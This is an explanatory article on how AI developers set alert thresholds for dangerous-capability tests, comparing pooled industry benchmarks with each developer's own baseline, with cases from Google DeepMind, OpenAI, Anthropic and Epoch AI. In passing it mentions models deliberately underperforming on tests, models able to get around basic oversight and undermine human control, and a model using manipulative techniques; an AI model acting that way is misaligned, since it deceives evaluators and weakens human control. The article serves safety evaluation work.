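# Alert thresholds for dangerous-capability tests of AI: pooled benchmarks or each developer's own baseline

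## What an alert threshold is and what it can be compared with

An alert threshold is the test result at which an AI developer treats a model as nearing a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies test their models for abilities that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and most of them write down in advance how much ability would call for added safeguards. The alert threshold lies below that level, and when a model's result reaches it, the developer examines the model more closely. The threshold could come from results pooled across the industry, from the developer's own earlier models, or from an analysis of the harm a model could do, and the choice affects which models set off the alert.

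### Tests, critical levels and early warning

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would help cause severe harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple example from cybersecurity. The tester gives the model program code that contains a security flaw. The model can get hidden information by exploiting the flaw, and it passes if it submits that information. Security specialists compete at the same kind of exercise, which they call "capture the flag". The model's score on a set of such tasks is the share it solves.

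Even this small test is hard to interpret. If the task was in the model's training data, the model may recall the solution, and the tester learns little about whether the model could find a new flaw. A model with internet access may look the flaw up, but if the tester cuts the connection, the test no longer resembles a real attack, since real attackers are online.

Capture-the-flag tasks are among the less resource-intensive tests of dangerous capabilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three common approaches. Developers can compare a new model with earlier ones on standard benchmarks. They can test for one skill whose absence experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique for biological weapons. Or they can simulate a large part of an attack, for instance by having novices attempt a safe stand-in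 for it with or without the model, and measuring how much better those with the model do (the "uplift"). Simulations give the most direct evidence, but running one for every model may take too many resources. That is a good part of the practical case for an alert threshold, which lets developers use a less demanding test to decide when to run a more demanding one. Much of this testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026.

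The critical level is the level of ability at which a model, without added safeguards, could contribute to severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls this the "Critical Capability Level". To define it, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the level if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional expected harm.

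OpenAI's equivalent document, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes both. "High" means that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. "Critical" means a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well. Constantin (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, so these definitions may change.

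An alert threshold is set below the critical level because developers test at intervals, and a model can pass the critical level between one round and the next. Safeguards also take time to build, and a measured score may understate what the model can do. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, which announced the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached the critical level. Under the April 2026 version's definition, an alert threshold should flag that a model may reach a critical level before the company's next full assessment.

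That definition concerns time as much as ability. A score that gives ample warning to a developer that tests every month could come far too late for one that tests once a year. Google also allows the use of expert judgement and other information in setting the threshold, so it need not be a single number. The framework contains no formula for the threshold and does not specify which past results, if any, should inform it. Here the term means a test result, because that is what can be compared with a baseline.

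The safety buffer is the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level. It has to cover growth in ability between tests, the time the developer needs to respond, and error in the measurement. Users also find better prompts and tools after a release, so a model may show abilities months later that nobody could draw out at launch. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests leaving room for such improvement, or treating a test result as valid only for a limited time. The right size of the buffer depends heavily on how fast models are improving, and Google reserves the right to test more often or adjust the threshold if progress makes the buffer too thin. Google may also update the threshold if a model reaches it but proves to be far from the critical level.

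### Three questions behind one number

Whether a model has crossed an alert threshold depends on which ability is considered dangerous, what test score should raise the alert, and which past results that score is compared with.

Whether a model is dangerous depends on attackers, defenders, weapons and networks, so no benchmark can settle the question alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that in cybersecurity the answer keeps changing, because new flaws emerge and defenders patch old ones.

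To choose the threshold score, a developer has to translate a dangerous capability into a test result. A developer may be quite sure that a model able to break into well-protected systems unaided is dangerous, but have no idea whether such a model would solve 70% or 95% of a given set of capture-the-flag tasks. One convention in biology is to compare performance with that of human experts. If a novice using the model still performs well below expert level on the key tasks, the developer concludes that the obstacle to an attack remains. This assumes that risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level, which someone could reasonably doubt.

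Which past results to compare a new model with is a separate question. Even if a developer proves that its new model made the largest jump in test scores in the company's history, that doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

Part of the muddle comes from the word "baseline". OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools people had in 2021. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. Gekker and colleagues mention setting a threshold at whatever exceeds the capabilities that attackers already have. All of these are comparisons of harm with and without a model, and they belong to the danger question. The baselines at issue in the choice of an alert threshold are sets of earlier test results. (The two can meet. One of Google's critical levels for AI research applies when a model has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates,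 so there the historical record is part of the definition of the danger.)

Gekker and colleagues want developers to agree on capability thresholds when they design the test. Disagreement among experts about the threshold does much less damage at that stage than when a finished model is awaiting release.

### The two baselines

A pooled baseline is a reference level computed from the models of several developers on common tests. A developer-specific baseline is computed only from one developer's earlier models or rate of progress. The two can be far apart, as an invented example shows.

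In a hypothetical test of 100 cyber tasks, last year's models across the industry solved 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so roughly two thirds of them scored between 50 and 70. A pooled rule might trigger an alert at 80, two standard deviations above the average. A developer-specific rule might trigger one when a new model improves on its predecessor by more than twice that developer's usual gain. Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, each test a new model.

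| Developer | Earlier models | New model | Pooled rule | Developer-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 30, 33, 36, 39 | 58 | Line at 80: no alert | Line at 45: alert |
| Birch | 50, 62, 74 | 86 | Line at 80: alert | Line at 98: no alert |

Alder's new model scores slightly below the industry average, so comparing it with other companies' models would not raise an alert. But it gained 19 points over Alder's previous model, when Alder's usual gain is 3. Alder may have found a better way to train models, or the test questions may have leaked into the training data. Either would be worth knowing before the next model arrives. Birch's new model gained 12 points, as Birch's models always do, but its score is now well above the usual range for the industry.

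Suppose next that an analysis of the harm puts the critical level at a score of 90. Birch's own line, at 98, is above that level, so a Birch model could become dangerous without raising an alert. The pooled line is below the critical level, but only by 10 points, which is less than the usual increase from one Birch model to the next. A Birch model that scored 79 would raise no alert, and its successor would probably score 91. If the critical level were 55 instead, both new models would already be above it, and the pooled rule would have raised no alert for Alder. Developers can adjust either rule. Birch could cap its line below 90, for example, but it would have to base the cap on something other than its own record.

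### False alarms, missed alarms and elicitation

A false alarm is an alert for a model that is far below the critical level. A missed alarm occurs when a model reaches that level without an earlier alert. For a given test, lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed ones, and raising it does the opposite.

A false alarm uses up experts' time and may delay a useful model, but a missed alarm can do more harm by letting a dangerous model be released without the safeguards it needs. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may therefore lean towards sending too many models for further assessment. But Gekker and colleagues warn that people may lose trust in an overly strict evaluation and disregard it when a real risk appears. An alert that every new model sets off also doesn't help the developer decide which model to examine first.

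Whether a model triggers an alert depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing time. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, but it can also result from refusals, poor prompts or deliberate underperformance by the model. Testers therefore often keep a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions, connect it to suitable tools and let it work for longer. How much effort is enough depends on how much a real attacker would put in. Google concedes that outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk, and concludes that the evaluations have to be conservative to compensate.

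Weak elicitation leads to missed alarms, while uneven elicitation more subtly distorts the comparison with earlier models. If Alder's testers worked much harder on the new model than on its predecessors, some of those 19 points come from the extra effort and not from greater capability.

### An alert and a limit that stops work

When a model reaches an alert threshold under Google's framework, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans focus on safeguards, but a plan may consist of updating the threshold if the model turns out to be far from dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that a Google DeepMind model crossed the alert threshold for cybersecurity without reaching the critical level. Neither the alert threshold nor the critical level automatically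 halts development or release. At the critical level, both can continue if Google judges its security measures adequate and, for release, the remaining risk acceptable.

Limits that stop work are separate from alert thresholds. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve published policies it compared, and conditions for halting deployment in nine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which the AI developer Magic uses both an alert and a stop. If a Magic model exceeds set scores on certain benchmarks, the company begins running its dangerous-capability evaluations. If the company has not yet developed adequate evaluations, it halts further model development until they are ready.

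OpenAI followed this sequence in 2026, though it used an assessment instead of a published alert score. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at that level on September 1 because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Stopping rules appear in a separate document, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which describes a safety review that a model must pass to advance from one stage to the next, pauses in internal training, and a decision to hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

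The distinction affects the choice of baseline because halting a training run requires stronger evidence than ordering more tests. A rough comparison with a handful of earlier models may justify two weeks of expert testing, but it would be a weak reason to halt a company's largest training run.

There are three views on how developers should set the alert threshold. The first is that they should derive it from the pooled results of many companies' models on common tests, because a single company's record is short and may be unusual. The second is that each developer should derive it from its own earlier models and rate of progress, because the tests and elicitation are similar enough for a jump in scores to be informative only within a single developer. The third is that developers should start from the harm, work out what score corresponds to the critical level, and use past results only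 to decide how far below that score to set the alert.

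## The case for thresholds drawn from many developers' results

The simplest argument for a pooled baseline is that a model's danger does not depend on who built it. Two models that can break into the same hospital network pose the same problem for the hospital, but developer-specific rules can treat them differently. In the Alder and Birch example, the alert line on one test was 45 for Alder and 98 for Birch, so a model that scored 70 would have set off an alert only at Alder. Supporters of pooling find that hard to defend in a safety rule, especially since Birch's line is higher only because its models have been improving faster.

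A developer's own record is short, and a new company has none. A newcomer with experienced researchers and enough computing power might produce a first model close to the best existing ones, and a rule based on past gains would have nothing to compare it with. Pooled results provide far more models for comparison. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

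Pooling also lets outsiders check the result. When a developer bases its alert threshold on private tests of unreleased models, only its own staff can tell whether the threshold is sensible, but anyone with access to a model can repeat a common test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) already runs its own tests on leading models and tracks the best result so far in each field. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the first success on expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require ten or more years of experience, to 2025. In 2023 the best models could manage only tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience.

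Leading developers' models are also close in capability. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models in late 2025 lay within a range of about 0.2 units on their scale, and that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, so the range amounts to four or five months of progress. If one company's model sets off an alert, its rivals can expect to reach the same point soon, but they can use the warning only if they measure capability in the same way.

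### How an index combines different tests

Companies don't all run the same tests, and any one test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tries to address both problems with a capability index that gives each model a single score. The index is based on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

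The index rests on the assumption that each model has one level of ability, much as a chess player has a rating. Each benchmark has a difficulty, just as chess puzzles can have ratings of their own, and a slope. The formula for a model's expected score is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's ability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises as ability passes that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles.

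| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose that Alder has run its latest model only on WeirdML, where it scored 59%, and Birch has run its own only on ARC-AGI, where it scored 72%. Birch's model looks better by 13 percentage points. But the formula gives both models an ability of 150, because a strong model gains more on ARC-AGI's steeper slope. If Birch's model had also scored 59%, its ability would have been only about 147. (One score per model keeps the arithmetic simple. Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it includes a model.)

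A computer estimates the difficulties and slopes, along with the models' abilities, from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, the table had 38 columns and 1,324 scores, and about four fifths of the cells were empty. The computer starts with a guess for every ability, difficulty and slope, uses the formula to predict the score in each filled cell, and compares the prediction with the real score. It then adjusts all the guesses together until the predictions fit the real scores as closely as possible.

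The method works because many models have taken several of the same tests. If models that do well elsewhere all score badly on a new benchmark, the best fit gives that benchmark a high difficulty, and a decent score on it then indicates more capability than the same score on an easier one. Without enough overlap, the fit couldn't distinguish a hard test from a weak set of models.

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. It has to fix two scores because the fit does not determine where the scale begins or how large a point is. For example, adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, because only the difference between ability and difficulty enters the formula. The current version also gives each model a range that should contain its true ability with 90% probability. A developer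 setting an alert threshold can therefore decide in advance whether to act when the middle of the range crosses the threshold or as soon as the top does.

Supporters of pooling favor it mainly because the calculation uses only benchmark scores. Epoch AI makes no assumption about who built a model, when it came out or how much computing power went into it. If models from Alder and Birch get the same scores on the same tests, they get the same place on the scale, however the two developers' earlier models scored.

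Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's abilities, and they checked how much information this simplification loses. Their formula accounted for about 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and about 71% on those with more than 25. The errors differed by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

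That is a modest problem for a general ranking but could be a serious one for an alert threshold. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly on virus research could be dangerous but weak at mathematics, and a threshold on the general index would miss it. One remedy is to estimate several abilities for each model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four, which also helps with tests that are trivial for people but hard for models. Another remedy is to build a separate index from tests in the dangerous field.

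The size of the steps on the scale also matters. An alert line only requires a scale that ranks models correctly, but a safety buffer also requires steps of about equal size. A developer that places its alert five points below the critical level is assuming that five points represent about the same growth anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens the index to IQ and argues that no existing measure of AI ability has steps of equal size. If that's right, developers should be wary of reusing a buffer that worked for last year's models.

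Ho and colleagues also tested whether their index could detect a sudden speed-up in AI progress. They simulated models' abilities starting to grow twice as fast, then tried to detect the change from benchmark scores alone. With a moderate amount of noise, they could do so within two or three months. But in simulations without a speed-up, the method still gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They suggest using it alongside other evidence to flag cases for further investigation. That false alarm rate is tolerable if an alert only leads to more testing.

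### Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber index

Epoch AI has also built a cybersecurity index, which it used to settle an argument about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software, and claimed it was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks.

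Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks from government testers, academics, security companies and AI developers. Scores on the resulting index had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

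The sceptics had some evidence for their view. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was indeed very close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic released to its partners was much stronger. Many of the benchmarks in the first comparisons were also close to saturation, so even a large difference in ability produced only a small difference in scores. Once harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym became available, Epoch AI could add them to the same scale, and the gap showed up clearly. A developer with a threshold on a single benchmark would have had to choose a new test and set a new threshold.

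A common scale lets outsiders see how far apart different companies' models are, which they could not see from each company's own history alone. One of the component tests, CyScenarioBench from the security company Irregular, measures how often a model carries out a simulated attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview did so in 29.2% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5, in 36.7%. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro never did. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the results from different companies were comparable.

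Suppose developers had agreed to examine any model more than five months ahead of the pooled trend. On the central estimates, Mythos Preview would have set off the alert, but GPT-5.5 would not have. The interval for Mythos Preview extends down to three months, however, so it is uncertain whether even this very large jump passed the threshold. The early version probably would not have set off the alert, which is a reason to repeat the test during training.

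Timing is a more practical weakness. Epoch AI published its analysis on June 11, about two months after Anthropic had released the model to its partners. A developer that wants a warning before release has to run the common tests itself, and outsiders can't check the result until they can use the model. This somewhat weakens the argument from transparency.

The index also covers only part of the danger, and a pooled threshold can't warn of an ability that the common tests leave out. Most of the index's benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding new flaws in source code, so it looked at real software instead. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that increase may reflect more searching, because Project Glasswing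 came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI tools had already scanned, got one low-severity flaw and four false positives from Mythos Preview.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure that does not use benchmarks. He wants developers to compare their models by it and to use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. It mainly reflects pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word).

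To measure it, testers take a text and look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the logarithms of those probabilities, with the sign reversed:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave the correct token at position $i$. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%, its log-perplexity is about 0.92. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0.

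OpenAI took its measurements on its internal codebase because it relies most on those figures to track its progress in pretraining. The middle column below converts them into the probability a model typically gave to the correct token, assuming the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
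| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | The next window: new abilities that he cannot name |

Even tiny differences in perplexity can matter, because small gains in prediction have repeatedly come with abilities that nobody had aimed for. Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities and that later methods mostly bring them out. Benchmarks measure whatever people thought worth testing at the time. Most modern benchmarks would be of little use for testing GPT-2, and GPT-4 had largely saturated those that people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Perplexity doesn't become outdated in this way, and Pachocki expects it to stay informative even if AI systems take over much of AI research.

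He proposes that developers agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window by the time anyone first uses them, which amounts to an alert threshold. He also proposes common limits that developers would not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

Perplexity also has an advantage over computing power as a measure. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so a model can become more capable without crossing a compute threshold. Ho and colleagues put the saving at roughly a factor of six each year, though their estimates for different model families ranged from one to fifty. Perplexity falls when a training method improves, even if computation stays the same. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, considered perplexity much better than compute alone, but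 wasn't sure it was exactly the right measure.

The main problem with a threshold on perplexity alone is that it misses so much progress. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 lie close together on OpenAI's graph although almost three years separate them, so such a threshold would have treated GPT-5.2 as hardly more worrying than GPT-4. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that the model got every problem right on a 2025 mathematics competition and solved 40.3% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The capability index does reflect this kind of progress. Even GPT-5, an earlier model than GPT-5.2, scored 2.65 on the scale that Ho and colleagues used, against 1.60 for GPT-4, a gap equal to nearly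 two years of progress at the frontier.

A defender could answer that a warning should be about what a model might become able to do. If GPT-4 already had much of the underlying ability, its low perplexity was a good reason to worry early. But I doubt a developer could have done much with such a warning.

The graph did not show which abilities would emerge, or when. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

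Pachocki lists most of these problems himself. He concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, and that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Direct comparison is also hard because developers use different training data and test sets and split text into tokens differently. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of it is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. As models approach that floor, smaller drops in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability. A developer that kept its alert 0.05 above a critical level would therefore have a shrinking safety buffer.

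The link between perplexity and the new abilities is also in some doubt. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics at about 0.76, but notes that nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time, so the lower perplexity may not have been the cause. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is unlikely but possible. He favours a shared measure and still supports publishing the figures, but he says that changes in perplexity between models of the same family matter most at first, which is a concession to the developer-specific view.

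Pachocki proposes limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", which leaves room for a sensible compromise. Perplexity could flag a new base model for closer study, and a capability index could track what later training adds to it.

### Simpler triggers and reference models

A pooled threshold doesn't need elaborate statistics. One score that triggers Magic's dangerous-capability evaluations is 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. That is just above the 48.8% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on problems from spring 2024. So in effect, Magic starts testing for dangerous capabilities when its models can program about as well as one of the leading models of that time. The test is public and costs little to run, but it would miss a model that was good at biology and poor at programming.

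METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* turns the same idea into a template for companies whose models are well behind the best. The company starts with inexpensive tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, with thresholds somewhat below the best scores of early 2024. It adds cheap tests in the dangerous fields, with thresholds well below the results of both human experts and other developers' models. On BioLP-Bench, a test of biological laboratory protocols, the reference scores are 38.4% for the average expert, 33% for OpenAI's o1 and 20% for GPT-4o. METR leaves the thresholds blank for the company to fill in.

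If a model reaches any of these thresholds, the company moves on to thorough evaluations and the accompanying safeguards. It must do the same if it has specially trained a model on chemical or biological data, whatever the scores. This condition covers specialised models that a general index would miss, and applying it requires no test.

The template also allows a company to argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing the model's general abilities with those of another developer's model that has already been thoroughly evaluated. This is probably the most practical benefit of pooling. A small company can rely on expensive tests that a larger one has paid for, as long as its own model is clearly weaker. The argument does not work for the world's most capable model, because there is no stronger model to compare it with.

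Independent organisations can do some of this comparison. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, runs a monitoring platform that covers models from 15 leading developers. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which presents its first quarterly report, from 2025, reports that only four models scored above 80 on a test of honesty, while 30% scored below 50. Outsiders can use results like these to compare companies, but a company could not use them in place of a capability threshold, because honesty and the strength of safeguards are different from dangerous ability.

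The same goes for AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that tests how well a system resists prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. The test counts harmful answers, so a model that could explain how to build a weapon but always refused would do well, while an incapable model that readily gave harmful advice would do badly.

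Its grading is still a useful example of how a pooled reference works. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the reference system combines the two best-performing open models below a certain size. Suppose the reference system gives harmful answers to 4% of the prompts. Another system then earns a "Good" if it gives harmful answers to between 2% and 6%, and a "Poor" above 12%. If next year's reference system gives harmful answers to only 2%, an unchanged system at 4% will drop from "Good" to "Fair". Only the top grade has a fixed standard, which MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* sets at fewer than 0.1% harmful answers.

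A moving reference pushes standards up for harmful answers, because companies have to keep pace with better systems, but it can lower them for dangerous abilities. If the alert threshold is always two standard deviations above the industry average, it rises as everyone's models become more capable, and a score that would have set off an alert last year no longer does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises a related concern that companies measuring their risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. METR's template avoids the drift by tying its reference scores to a fixed date. However, as models improve, more of them will pass the old scores, until nearly every new model sets off the alert.

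## The case for each developer's own baseline

A developer that compares each new model with its previous one avoids outdated reference scores, because the reference is updated with every release. The stronger argument for a developer-specific baseline is that a difference in scores reflects a difference between models only if both were tested under the same conditions, and a developer can usually ensure this only for its own models.

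### What a developer can hold constant

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, gives a good example of how much test conditions matter. In one task, a model has to make a piece of low-level code run as fast as possible. With Anthropic's standard harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory, Mythos Preview made the code 399 times faster, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, made it 190 times faster. With an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster. Comparing only the best score for each model would therefore make the older one look better.

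A developer can also repeat old tests. While preparing the card, Anthropic found a bug that had restricted some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once. It retested Opus 4.6 and published corrected scores. Outsiders who find such a flaw may no longer have access to the older model.

Developers know things about their models that test scores don't show. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was generally better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, and that the company had not deliberately trained it on them. The improvement therefore probably came from better general ability. If Anthropic had trained the model for such tasks, the same rise in scores might have reflected little improvement outside the tests.

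Developers can also test versions of their models without safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.1 tended to refuse some of the biology tasks, so Anthropic took several of its scores from an earlier version that lacked the usual restrictions.

The most practical advantage is speed. Epoch AI's comparison of Mythos Preview with its rivals came out about two months after the model's release to partners. By contrast, in August 2026 OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next model, and announced this the next day. No public comparison could have existed then, because the public did not have the model.

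The case for a company's own data is perhaps strongest for AI research. Google has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to bring out a model's abilities, but it doesn't expect any outside group to put much more effort into AI research than it does. For the critical levels in that field, it may therefore use information about how much its own research has sped up, alongside formal tests.

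### Google DeepMind's cyber alert

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an alert on one of the company's own tests. To design the test, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. Experts estimated what each stage of an attack had cost and how much of it AI might automate. The company identified four key skills from this work: gathering information about a target, building attack tools, using existing ones, and staying hidden.

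Google DeepMind and an outside partner then wrote 50 challenges that test these skills, 12 of them hard enough for an experienced professional. The model works in a harness that lets it run commands, write scripts and search the web. A challenge counts as solved if any of the model's attempts captures the hidden flag.

Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it above the alert threshold. It solved two of the 11 with shortcuts that the designers did not intend, and without those two its score would have been 9. The company's experts counted them after reading the records of those attempts and deciding that the model could probably have solved both challenges the intended way. An outsider who saw only the score could not have made that judgement.

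Google DeepMind then ran a harder test. It had expected the first set of challenges to become too easy for its models and had already commissioned 13 more realistic ones. Each simulates a complete attack, in which the model might have to explore a target, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and then exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but kept its safeguards against cyber misuse in place as a precaution.

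The alert worked as intended. The first set of challenges could hardly have settled the question alone, because a model that has solved 11 of 12 has almost no room left to improve.

The preliminary result of 0 out of 13 doesn't show how large the safety buffer is, because a model that fails at the last stage of every attack gets the same score as one that fails at the first.

The number of attempts can also distort comparisons within one company. Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 200 attempts per challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 2% chance of solving a challenge on each try has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, but a 98% chance in 200. A company that gives its new model more attempts than the old one can therefore produce a jump in the score without any increase in ability,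 so its own baseline is a controlled comparison only if it keeps the test conditions the same.

The alert threshold also may not have come from Gemini's past results. The company chose the skills by studying real attacks, which is closer to the harm-based view. The example supports private tests and comparisons with earlier models more strongly than it supports calculating the threshold from a company's record.

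Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both set off a cyber alert under an earlier version of the framework, before Gemini 3 Pro did. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record of Google's model card, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also set off the alert but didn't reach the critical level. By then the alert couldn't distinguish one new Gemini model from the next, so Google had to rely on harder tests to tell whether the danger was growing.

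Comparing a model with its predecessor can also prevent a false alarm. In simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google DeepMind also tested whether the models changed what people believed and did, in a study with 610 participants. It found no statistically significant difference between the two models, and the results were not near the alert threshold for manipulation.

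### Tracked Capability Levels

In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels below its critical ones. A model reaches a tracked level when it could contribute to significant but not severe harm. It then gets a risk assessment and safeguards in proportion to that harm.

Google has defined two capability levels. The first covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of a significant attack. The second covers a model's understanding of its own situation and its skill at getting around basic oversight. A model reaches it if, without added safeguards, Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

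A tracked level marks a danger that already deserves a response, whereas an alert threshold warns of a worse danger ahead. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, draws the same distinction and welcomes the new levels because they lead to earlier action. It also points out that Google doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, although that is the only difference between the tracked and critical levels for weapons.

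Google has not defined a tracked level for cyberattacks, so the alert threshold is still the only formal marker below the critical level. For weapons, the new tracked level partly fills a gap, since Google had earlier decided that its latest model no longer met the alert threshold.

The same commentary criticises how much the framework depends on the company's own judgement. Google may involve outside experts "as needed", but it doesn't specify when it would do so or what information they would receive. This is a drawback of the developer-specific approach, because the people who know most about the tests also have a commercial interest in the result.

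### When a new version needs a new test

Developers change their models often, and fully assessing every version would take too long. They need a rule for deciding when a model has changed enough to require a full assessment, and the usual approach is to compare it with a predecessor.

Google fully assesses a new frontier model before releasing it outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version gets another full assessment if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To check, staff look at the version's origin, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its results on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests.

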